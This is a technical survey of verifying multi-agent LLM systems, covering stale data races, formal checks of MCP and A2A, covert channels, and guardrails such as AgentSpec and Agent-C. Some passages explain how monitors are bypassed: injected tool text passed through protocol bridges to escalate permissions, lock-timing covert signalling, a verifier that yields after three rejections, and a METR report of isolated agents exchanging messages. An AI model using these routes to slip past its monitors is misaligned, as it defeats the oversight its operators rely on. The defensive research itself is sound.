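A system without deadlocks can still fail if data changes during the seconds or minutes a language model takes to respond. In an example from *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026), a booking agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June. While it drafts the reservation, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books a flight for the 14th.

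Khan calls this stale generation. It occurs if agent B changes a value after agent A has read it and before A commits its own action. TLC found such a run with two agents and a single stored value. Khan defines three related faults:

- A tool disappears between the moment an agent plans to use it and the moment it makes the call.
- An agent relies on a result that another agent has since withdrawn.
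- The effects of two actions occur in a different order from the one the agent intended, so that a customer might receive a confirmation before the payment has gone through.

Databases have similar problems and established remedies. One is to lock the data while an agent works with it. Another is to check whether the data has changed before committing, and to start again if it has. In Khan's experiments, locking multiplied token use by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while checking before committing added about 8% on one workload. But unlike a database, an agent may already have sent an email or made a payment that it cannot undo.

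It is unclear how often stale generation happens in practice. In tests with real language models, it occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three workloads, but Khan designed the first and last workloads to produce extreme rates. He also reproduced a related fault in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, where one update silently overwrote another.

*Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) adapts the method computer processors use to keep local copies of shared data consistent. When one agent changes a document, the other agents' copies become invalid, and they must fetch the new version before using it. A TLA+ check with three agents and about 2,400 states confirmed, among other things, that two agents never hold the right to change the same document at once. This property failed when the step that invalidates copies was removed.

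Small checks like these are more informative when they fail than when they pass. Khan points out that a counterexample with two agents remains a counterexample even with idle agents added. But if a check finds no fault with two or three agents, adding a fourth may still cause one.

### Checking the published standards

Agents from different companies need common protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects language models to tools, and Agent-to-Agent (A2A) lets agents delegate tasks to each other. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) checked both protocols and three less established ones.

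The study first collected the clauses that affect behaviour, 37 for MCP, and noted whether each uses "must", "should" or "may". It then translated the clauses into TLA+ models, keeping the protocol's own steps separate from accidents, such as an expired password, and from an attacker's actions. The model checker TLC tested each model against eleven security principles, one at a time, so every violated principle has its own counterexample.

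Zheng and Zhang report 33 violations across the five protocols. How serious a violation is depends on whether the standard requires the principle or Zheng and Zhang added it. They give these examples:

| Principle | Protocol | What the standard says |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text cannot change the agent's instructions | MCP | must |
| Errors lead to a refusal | MCP | must |
| Credentials end with the session | MCP | should |
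| Users consent to sensitive operations | MCP | should |
| Every operation leaves a record | MCP | should |
| Tool descriptions carry proof of their origin | MCP | nothing |
| Agents pass on only permissions they hold | A2A | nothing |
| Messages have a defined format | ANP | nothing |
| Sessions have a complete set of states | ANP | nothing |

ANP is a negotiation protocol that so far exists as a white paper. The same principle can fall into different classes for different protocols. For example, MCP recommends consent and records, while A2A mentions neither.

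A violation in a row marked "nothing" means the standard has a gap, not that anyone has broken it. Zheng and Zhang make this distinction but do not say how many of the 33 violations belong to each class. Some principles are also stricter than the corresponding clause. MCP recommends that servers make access tokens expire and replace them regularly, whereas the formula requires the server to revoke all credentials as soon as a session closes. A server could therefore follow the recommendation and still violate the formula.

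Zheng and Zhang turned the counterexamples into tests to find out whether real software has the same faults. They ran 42 of these tests on the reference software for two protocols and on official example servers. They report that the tests confirmed violations but do not say how many. They found that MCP's reference software does not clean tool outputs, although the standard requires servers to do so. Whether this breaks the standard is debatable, since a server's developer could add the cleaning.

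The analysis also covers bridges, which are programs that connect two protocols. In one scenario, a tool returns text with hidden instructions through MCP. The bridge passes the text to an agent that uses A2A, which then gives another agent more permissions than it should. In another scenario, an operation requires consent under one protocol, but the bridge routes it through a protocol that doesn't require consent.

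TLC checked 21 properties across five models of such combinations and found violations of 20. Zheng and Zhang stress that checking each protocol separately could not have revealed these violations. This is true largely because the properties are about the bridge, which the separate models don't include. No standard restricts what bridges may do, so it is not surprising that almost every property fails. The result shows that the standards allow these attacks, but not how many deployed bridges are vulnerable.

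All these results are preliminary. Zheng and Zhang are withholding the full counterexamples until the developers have had time to respond. People had to interpret the documents, which may have introduced errors, and the protocols are changing quickly. The models contain only two or three agents, which matters little for the violations found but makes a passed check weak evidence.

### Channels that the description leaves out

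A proof about a protocol or topology covers only the channels in its description. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages.

Agents can communicate through anything that one of them can change and another can observe. Two agents without a direct link may share access to a folder, calendar or customer database. One can leave a comment in a program that the other later edits, or publish a web page that the other finds with a search tool. A person can also pass information between agents by copying text from one chat window into another.

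An engineer can find many of these channels by listing, for every resource, which agents can write to it and which can read it. The topology then needs a link from each writer to each reader. In the shop, this would reveal the path through the shared notes even if nobody had thought of the notes as a way to send messages. A tool that can open any web address or run any command needs links to everything it can reach.

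Even a lock can carry information. If the reader holds a lock during some seconds and not others, and the payer can tell whether the lock is free, the reader can send one bit per second. At that rate, a text of 1,000 tokens, or about 16,600 bits, would take more than four and a half hours. This is a slow way to send instructions covertly, but a single bit can reveal whether a customer has bought a pregnancy test.

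## Guardrails and runtime monitors

Every rule that holds for the refund agent depends on code that refuses certain calls. Such a check is called a guardrail. It can act on the language model's input text, its output text, or a proposed action. A runtime monitor is a guardrail that follows events over time, so its decision about a payment can depend on something that happened ten steps earlier. What an engineer can prove about a guardrail depends mainly on whether it is a fixed rule or a learned classifier.

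### Fixed rules and learned classifiers

A fixed rule is ordinary code, such as "reject any refund above £50 without an approval". A learned classifier is a neural network trained on labelled examples to answer questions that nobody knows how to write a fixed rule for, such as "Does this email contain instructions for the agent?" But the classifier reads the same unlimited variety of text as the agent, so it is just as hard to verify. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues say such guardrails are brittle in new hazardous situations because they rely on labelled data and on criteria specified in advance.

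In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested one such guardrail, DynaGuard, against their own system. DynaGuard is a language model with eight billion parameters that reads a policy in English and judges whether the agent complies. The agent used Qwen3-32B and was tested on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. On the shop's tasks, DynaGuard raised the share of runs that complied with the policy from 37.7% to 77.1%, but the share that both complied and completed the task fell from 25.5% to 9.6%.

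In one case, DynaGuard let the agent disclose the details of an order before the customer had identified herself, although the policy explicitly requires identification first. In 17 shop tasks, the customer tries to obtain something forbidden. Over three repetitions of these tasks, the agent did the intended harm in 10 of 51 runs with DynaGuard and in 7 of 51 without any guardrail. That difference could easily be due to chance, but these runs give no sign that DynaGuard helped.

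A fixed rule can also use a classifier's output. If the orchestrator sends every flagged email to a person for review, an engineer can prove that no flagged email reaches the payment tool without review, but cannot prove that the classifier flags every hostile email.

If the rules are fixed, an engineer can prove that every tool call goes through the guard, that the rules do not contradict one another, and that the monitor implements its formula.

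### Every tool call passes the guard

Security engineers call it complete mediation when there is no way around a guard. One can test for this on a graph of the system in the same way as for a human approval gate. In the deployed program, the simplest way to achieve it is to give only the guard the password to the payment service, so that code that bypasses the guard can't pay anyone.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) builds its guardrail into LangChain, a widely used framework for agents. LangChain runs the agent's loop in a single function, and AgentSpec intercepts that function before each action, after each result, and when the agent finishes. This covers every action that goes through the loop, but if a developer calls a payment service from another function, AgentSpec does not intercept the call.

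A monitor that checks every tool call can still miss effects when a tool runs code, because one call may contain a whole program. One AgentSpec rule prompts the user to inspect any program that requests a page from outside a list of trusted sites and outputs the content. AgentSpec checks the program's source text, so a program that builds the address in an unusual way might go undetected. Wang and colleagues consider the check a sufficient first safeguard and note that data-flow analysis could make it more accurate.

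A refusal also has to be final. In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), agents could revise rejected calls, but after three rejections in a row the software carried out the last proposal anyway. This rule was meant to keep the experiment going, and it took effect in only 28 of 1,980 episodes. In a real shop, it would let an agent get any refund through by proposing it three times.

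### Rules that do not contradict one another

Suppose the shop has a rule that refunds go back to the card the customer paid with. After a case of fraud, it adds a rule that refunds above £50 go to a gift card. Each rule is reasonable, but together they leave no permitted way to refund £80 to a customer who paid by card.

A solver can find this conflict if the engineer checks whether each kind of legitimate case has at least one permitted action. For the £80 refund, one rule requires payment to the original card and the other requires a gift card. No payment method is both, so the solver reports that the case has no solution. Checking only whether anything satisfies both rules would miss the conflict, because a guard that blocks every payment satisfies them.

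Rules about order can conflict in the same way. Together, "no payment before a confirmation" and "no confirmation before a payment" mean that neither event can ever happen. A solver can detect this by searching for a history that contains a payment and finding none.

A combination that is merely too strict is easier to overlook. Kamath and colleagues warn that chaining such rules can exclude more than intended. Suppose the shop wants customers to log in, then confirm, then pay. It might write "no payment before a confirmation" and "no confirmation before a login". If customers use the same confirmation tool for the newsletter, they have to log in for that too, although no payment follows.

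These checks require a language simple enough for a solver to analyse. Cedar, a rule language for access control, is analysable according to its designers, and Kamath and colleagues cite it as a forerunner. AgentSpec's conditions, however, are Python functions, which can be arbitrary programs, so no solver can compare them in general.

### A payment monitor in four events

A monitor for "no payment before approval" is a small automaton. It starts in the location "waiting", moves to "approved" when an approval occurs, and allows payments only in "approved". This implements the formula ¬pay W approve. A stricter version returns to "waiting" after each payment, so that every payment needs its own approval. The table shows both versions processing the same four events.

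| Event | Simple monitor | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|
| pay | blocks, stays in "waiting" | blocks, stays in "waiting" |
| approve | moves to "approved" | moves to "approved" |
| pay | allows, stays in "approved" | allows, moves to "waiting" |
| pay | allows, stays in "approved" | blocks, stays in "waiting" |

Neither automaton needs a location for violations, because a payment that the monitor blocks never takes place. A monitor that only reports would need one to record that the payment went out.

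One can prove by hand that the strict monitor requires a fresh approval before each payment. The proof first shows that the monitor is in "approved" exactly when there has been an approval since the last payment, or since the start if there has been no payment. This is true at the start, when there has been no approval and the monitor is in "waiting". It remains true after every event, because an approval moves the monitor to "approved", a payment moves it to "waiting", and any other event leaves its state unchanged. Since the monitor allows payments only from "approved", each payment must follow a fresh approval. The proof covers histories of any length, although the monitor stores only one bit.

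The proof assumes that the monitor handles one event at a time. If the language model requests two payments in parallel and the software checks both before it processes either, both checks pass because the location is still "approved", and the shop pays twice. To prevent this, the orchestrator has to read and change the location in one indivisible step.

The recorded events must also have actually happened. Kamath and colleagues, for example, added a tool to τ-bench that records the customer's confirmation. If the language model calls this tool without having asked the customer, the history contains a false confirmation. A monitor should instead get approvals from the software where a person clicks a button to approve.

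### AgentSpec: trigger, condition, response

An AgentSpec rule specifies a triggering event, conditions to check, and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user to confirm. The transfer goes through if Bob is the user's son, but needs confirmation if he is a new colleague with the same name.

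A monitor can also respond by stopping the agent, carrying out a fixed action, or having the language model examine its own plan. The last option returns the decision to the model, so one can prove only that the examination happens, not that it leads to a safe action.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on agents that write and run code, using 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agents started the Python interpreter in 422 cases, and hand-written rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. People then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless.

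The AgentSpec paper reports that AgentSpec stops over 90% of unsafe executions. This figure probably excludes two categories in which the rules flagged nothing and the programs turned out not to contain the bug the instruction had asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The rate varied widely among the remaining categories, and the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs that leak information through side channels.

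The results were clearer for simulated household robots, which have a small set of named actions. AgentSpec reduced the share of dangerous tasks that the agent carried out from up to 79% in a category to zero in all ten categories, while the agent's success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which allows pouring liquids only onto listed objects such as houseplants, covered 96 dangerous tasks. The developers therefore did not have to think of every object that water can damage.

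Evaluating the conditions took one to three milliseconds, while runs averaged 10 to 25 seconds. Speed is therefore no reason to avoid fixed rules, though waiting for a person's answer can take much longer.

### Agent-C: checking a call while the model writes it

Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, also covers rules that depend on earlier calls and on a database's contents. Each entry in its history records a tool's name, its arguments, the relevant database facts just before the call, and the output. Developers write rules with operators such as "before" and "after", and software translates them into first-order logic, which can express statements about all moments in a history.

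For example, the agent may look up an order only after it has found the customer by email, and the customer it found must own the order. Suppose somebody asks about an order without giving an email address:

1. The language model starts to generate a call to the lookup tool, first its name and then the order number.
2. Agent-C asks the database who owns the order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the history and asks the solver Z3 whether any continuation could satisfy the rules. The history contains no successful search for the customer, and later events cannot change that, so the answer is no.
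4. Agent-C discards the tokens back to the start of the tool's name, and the model generates again, with a penalty on repeating the same violation.
5. If the model has produced no permitted call after a set number of attempts, Agent-C records an error message, which the model reads on its next turn.

Going back to a chosen token requires access to the model's token probabilities. Commercial providers don't offer that, so with their models Agent-C rejects the complete call and prompts the model again. The guarantee is the same, but with Qwen3-8B on the shop's tasks, prompting again used about 600 output tokens per invocation instead of 359.

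Kamath and colleagues prove that if a history complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that Agent-C allows is added. A call goes through only if the Z3 solver finds a solution, so the call fails if Z3 times out. The proof also assumes that no other process changes the database. In a real shop, other employees and agents change it constantly, and an order could change owners between the check and the call.

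The tests covered 165 ordinary tasks and 34 in which the customer wants something forbidden. With GPT-5, the results were:

| Tasks | Kept to the policy, without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Completed within the policy, without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, ordinary (115) | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Airline, ordinary (50) | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Shop, forbidden request (17) | 70.6% | 100% | n/a | n/a |
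| Airline, forbidden request (17) | 78.4% | 100% | n/a | n/a |

Across all 199 tasks, GPT-5 followed the policy in 83.7% of runs without Agent-C and 100% with it. The theorem guarantees 100% for histories measured against the enforced rules, so this result mainly confirms that the software works. The completion rates are more informative because no theorem guarantees them. They rose slightly for GPT-5, and for the much weaker Qwen3-8B they rose from 11.3% to 42.1% on the shop's tasks, probably because precise refusals show the model which step it missed.

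These gains took extra computing time. Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds per ordinary task, compared with 333 seconds without a guardrail. Even with Agent-C, GPT-5 failed to complete 57% of the airline's ordinary tasks.

*VeriGuard* (2025) does more before the agent starts. According to Bensalem and colleagues, it generates a policy and formally verifies it offline, and a lightweight monitor then applies the policy during the run. They credit it with attack success rates close to zero. This division is appealing because the computationally heavy proof runs only once, and each call needs only a light check.

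### Plans written while the agent runs

Many agents never have a complete plan to check in advance. They choose each action after reading the result of the previous one, and some add tools or further agents along the way. A monitor can still check these agents' actions because it needs only the history and the next proposed event. The strict payment monitor works for plans of any length, including plans nobody anticipated. TraceFix's monitor likewise rejected undeclared channels and locks without knowing what the agents would do next.

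Some rules also depend on facts that are unknown when the plan is made. In an example by Bensalem and colleagues, a caregiver tells a robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. Software can check that the plan respects the rest periods before the robot moves. Sensors later detect a clinical procedure under way in room 15, so the robot must not enter. Software can check only while the robot is driving whether it is going too fast for a dark corridor.

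Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a safe agent needs three separately certified layers of checks. In their view, VeriGuard and Agent-C both work only in the layer that checks plans against instructions and policies. Their argument for checking at different stages is convincing, since no one can check a fact before it is available. It does not require three separate products, though, and they accept that one component could do all the checks as long as it does so at three different stages.

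One problem with changing a workflow during a run is that the monitor may still hold approvals given for the old plan. Suppose a person approves a refund of £80, and the agent then replaces its plan with one that refunds a different order. If the monitor stays in its "approved" state, it will allow the new refund. The orchestrator should return the monitor to "waiting" whenever the plan changes, or tie each approval to one exact call.

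The other problem is that existing rules may not cover new tools. A rule triggered by "pay" does not apply to a new tool called "wallet_transfer", even if that tool moves money. The safe default is to block every tool that the rules don't mention. This will annoy developers, but a forgotten rule will then cause an error message rather than an unguarded payment.

### Why a monitor cannot promise that the task will finish

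A monitor can stop a payment, but it can't make the language model propose the right one. If the model proposes only forbidden calls, or looks up the same order forever, a perfect monitor prevents every violation, but the customer still gets no refund.

Agent-C cannot guarantee that an agent fulfills a duty created by one of its own actions. Suppose a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens. Agent-C has to let the agent open a file, because the agent may still close it later. If the model then writes its final answer with the file still open, Agent-C ends the run in an error state. The theorem about complete runs covers only runs that end in the safe state, so it guarantees that a run with an open file never counts as properly finished, but not that the agent closes the file.

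The solver's check is also optimistic, because it passes if at least one continuation satisfies the rule, whereas a model checker examines every continuation. Suppose the shop requires a signed receipt after each cash refund. Agent-C allows the payment because the customer could still sign, but the customer then leaves without signing. Where the signature matters, the shop should require it before paying, because a monitor can fully enforce a rule about past events.

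ProbGuard and AgentGuard try to look ahead by estimating from observed runs how the current one will continue. Pandya and colleagues approach the future differently, with ideas from control theory. They define a margin ℓ that is positive in acceptable states and negative in failures. For a shopping agent, it could be the bank balance minus the amount the user needs to live on. The value of a situation is then

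V = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ).

V is the smallest margin that will occur if the agent acts as safely as possible from now on. If V is negative, a failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Suppose the account holds £1,000 and must never fall below £900. The agent is about to sign up for a service that costs £60 a month for two months, with no way to cancel. Signing costs nothing today, so a rule that checks the current balance allows it. But the balance will fall to £880, so V drops from 100 to −20 when the agent signs. A guardrail that checked V would block the contract.

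A good guardrail would also be able to do something other than refuse, because blocking an action is not always safe. If a car is moving at 10 metres per second towards an obstacle 10 metres away and the guardrail only blocks the steering command, the car hits the obstacle a second later. Pandya and colleagues therefore replace a dangerous action with one from a fallback policy that maximises the safety margin. They report that this worked better than flagging and blocking in simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance.

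Nobody can compute V exactly for an agent that reads arbitrary text. Pandya and colleagues train a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate it, so their guardrail comes without a proof. For the refund shop, a turn limit followed by a handover to staff is still more reliable. It guarantees that every case closes, though not that the agent resolves it.

### Blocked actions and finished tasks

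The main practical objection to guardrails is that blocking unsafe actions may leave an agent that is safe and useless, or not even safe. The study that Dantas and colleagues cite for this is by Sah and colleagues, who tested two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench. They compared three set-ups:

- The model calls tools directly.
- The model plays three parts in turn. It plans, proposes an action, and then checks the proposal as a "verifier", without being shown the policy again for this purpose.
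- The verifier's prompt also contains the policy rules.

The experiment ran 165 tasks three times in each of three set-ups with two models, for a total of 2,970 episodes. The verifier intercepted up to 94% of the forbidden tool calls, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks succeeded without a violation. The table compares the first set-up with the last.

| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, verifier with rules | Completed safely, verifier with rules |
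|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The rates of safe success were just as low without the verifier, so it did not cause them. If anything, it raised them a little. With the verifier, the agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, which is the "verifier tax" of the title. The verifier intercepted many violations, but safe success remained low, so it did not make the agents compliant.

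Sah and colleagues explain this by the agents' failure to find a permitted alternative after a refusal. Many violations were also of a kind the verifier was bad at detecting, such as using customer or order numbers that did not come from any record. Across all three set-ups, 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's episodes in the shop contained a violation of this kind. That is hard to reconcile with a verifier that intercepts 94% of forbidden calls. Perhaps the verifier and the later audit counted different things.

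These numbers may not generalise. Both models are small by current standards and struggled with the tasks even when violations did not count. The verifier was a language model, so the study tested a learned guardrail rather than a fixed rule. No one has replicated the study, and Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating.

On the same benchmark, however, strict enforcement by Agent-C raised the share of tasks completed within the policy from 11.3% to 42.1% for the shop and from 12.0% to 39.3% for the airline, using Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than either of these models. The two studies are not directly comparable because they encoded the policies differently and used different simulated customers. But the results suggest that exact rules with useful feedback can help an agent finish tasks, and that blocking need not lead to low completion.

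Sah and colleagues recommend moving from textual verifiers to code, and propose a gate that rejects any identifier that does not appear in an earlier tool result. A monitor can store the identifiers that tools return and check each new call against that list. The gate would remove the most common violation in their shop tasks, although the agent would still have to find another way to complete the task.

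The objection is right that an engineer should not report the share of blocked actions as a measure of success. A shop needs to know how many tasks the agent completes successfully without breaking the rules, with and without the guardrail.

### When the rule itself is wrong

If a language model mistranslates a policy into logic, a monitor that implements the resulting formula perfectly will still enforce the wrong rule, so it matters how often these translations are accurate.

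In older results from a benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) kept their meaning. PDDL describes a planning problem by its facts, its goal, and the preconditions and effects of each action. A translation can be valid PDDL and still describe a different problem, so a grammar check alone cannot detect this error.

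Later results are better, though they measure different things. Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from descriptions of risks and some examples. The rules caught 87.3% of risky programs and prevented five of eight traffic violations. For household robots, the paper reports a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 71.0%, so the rules missed 29% of dangerous tasks. It also gives 95.6% as the share of dangerous tasks that the rules stopped, which contradicts the 71.0% recall.

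Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's policy for Agent-C. The translation contained some unnecessary checks, but with Qwen3-8B it gave the same compliance and completion rates as the hand-written rules. In Lean4Agent, only about 2.5% of the conditions that the newer Claude Opus 4.6 wrote were wrong. Language models have probably become much better at this task since the PDDL results, but nobody has shown this on a common benchmark.

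Some of o1's rules had errors. One rule was meant to protect critical configuration files but covered only the files named in the examples. A rule about misplaced candles did not check whether the robot was holding a lit one. A rule meant to prevent dangerous pouring banned all pouring of liquids, including watering plants. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane.

Rules that are too loose can go unnoticed for years, whereas overly strict ones tend to be noticed because users complain when an agent can't do its job. Hand-written rules can also be too loose. In an example by Kamath and colleagues, refunds must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Their published formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", without itself checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer.

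The best reply to this objection is that people can inspect a written rule and correct it once for all future runs, which they can't do with a judgement encoded in a network's weights. To help with the inspection, the shop can have two people, or two different models, translate the policy independently, and then use a solver to find a case that one version allows and the other forbids. If only the second translator had required the gift card to be on the customer's account, the solver could produce an example in which the refund goes to a card that isn't. An employee who has never seen a formula can say whether the shop wants to allow that. The solver finds no difference if both translators misread the policy in the same way, so it is better if they don't use the same language model.
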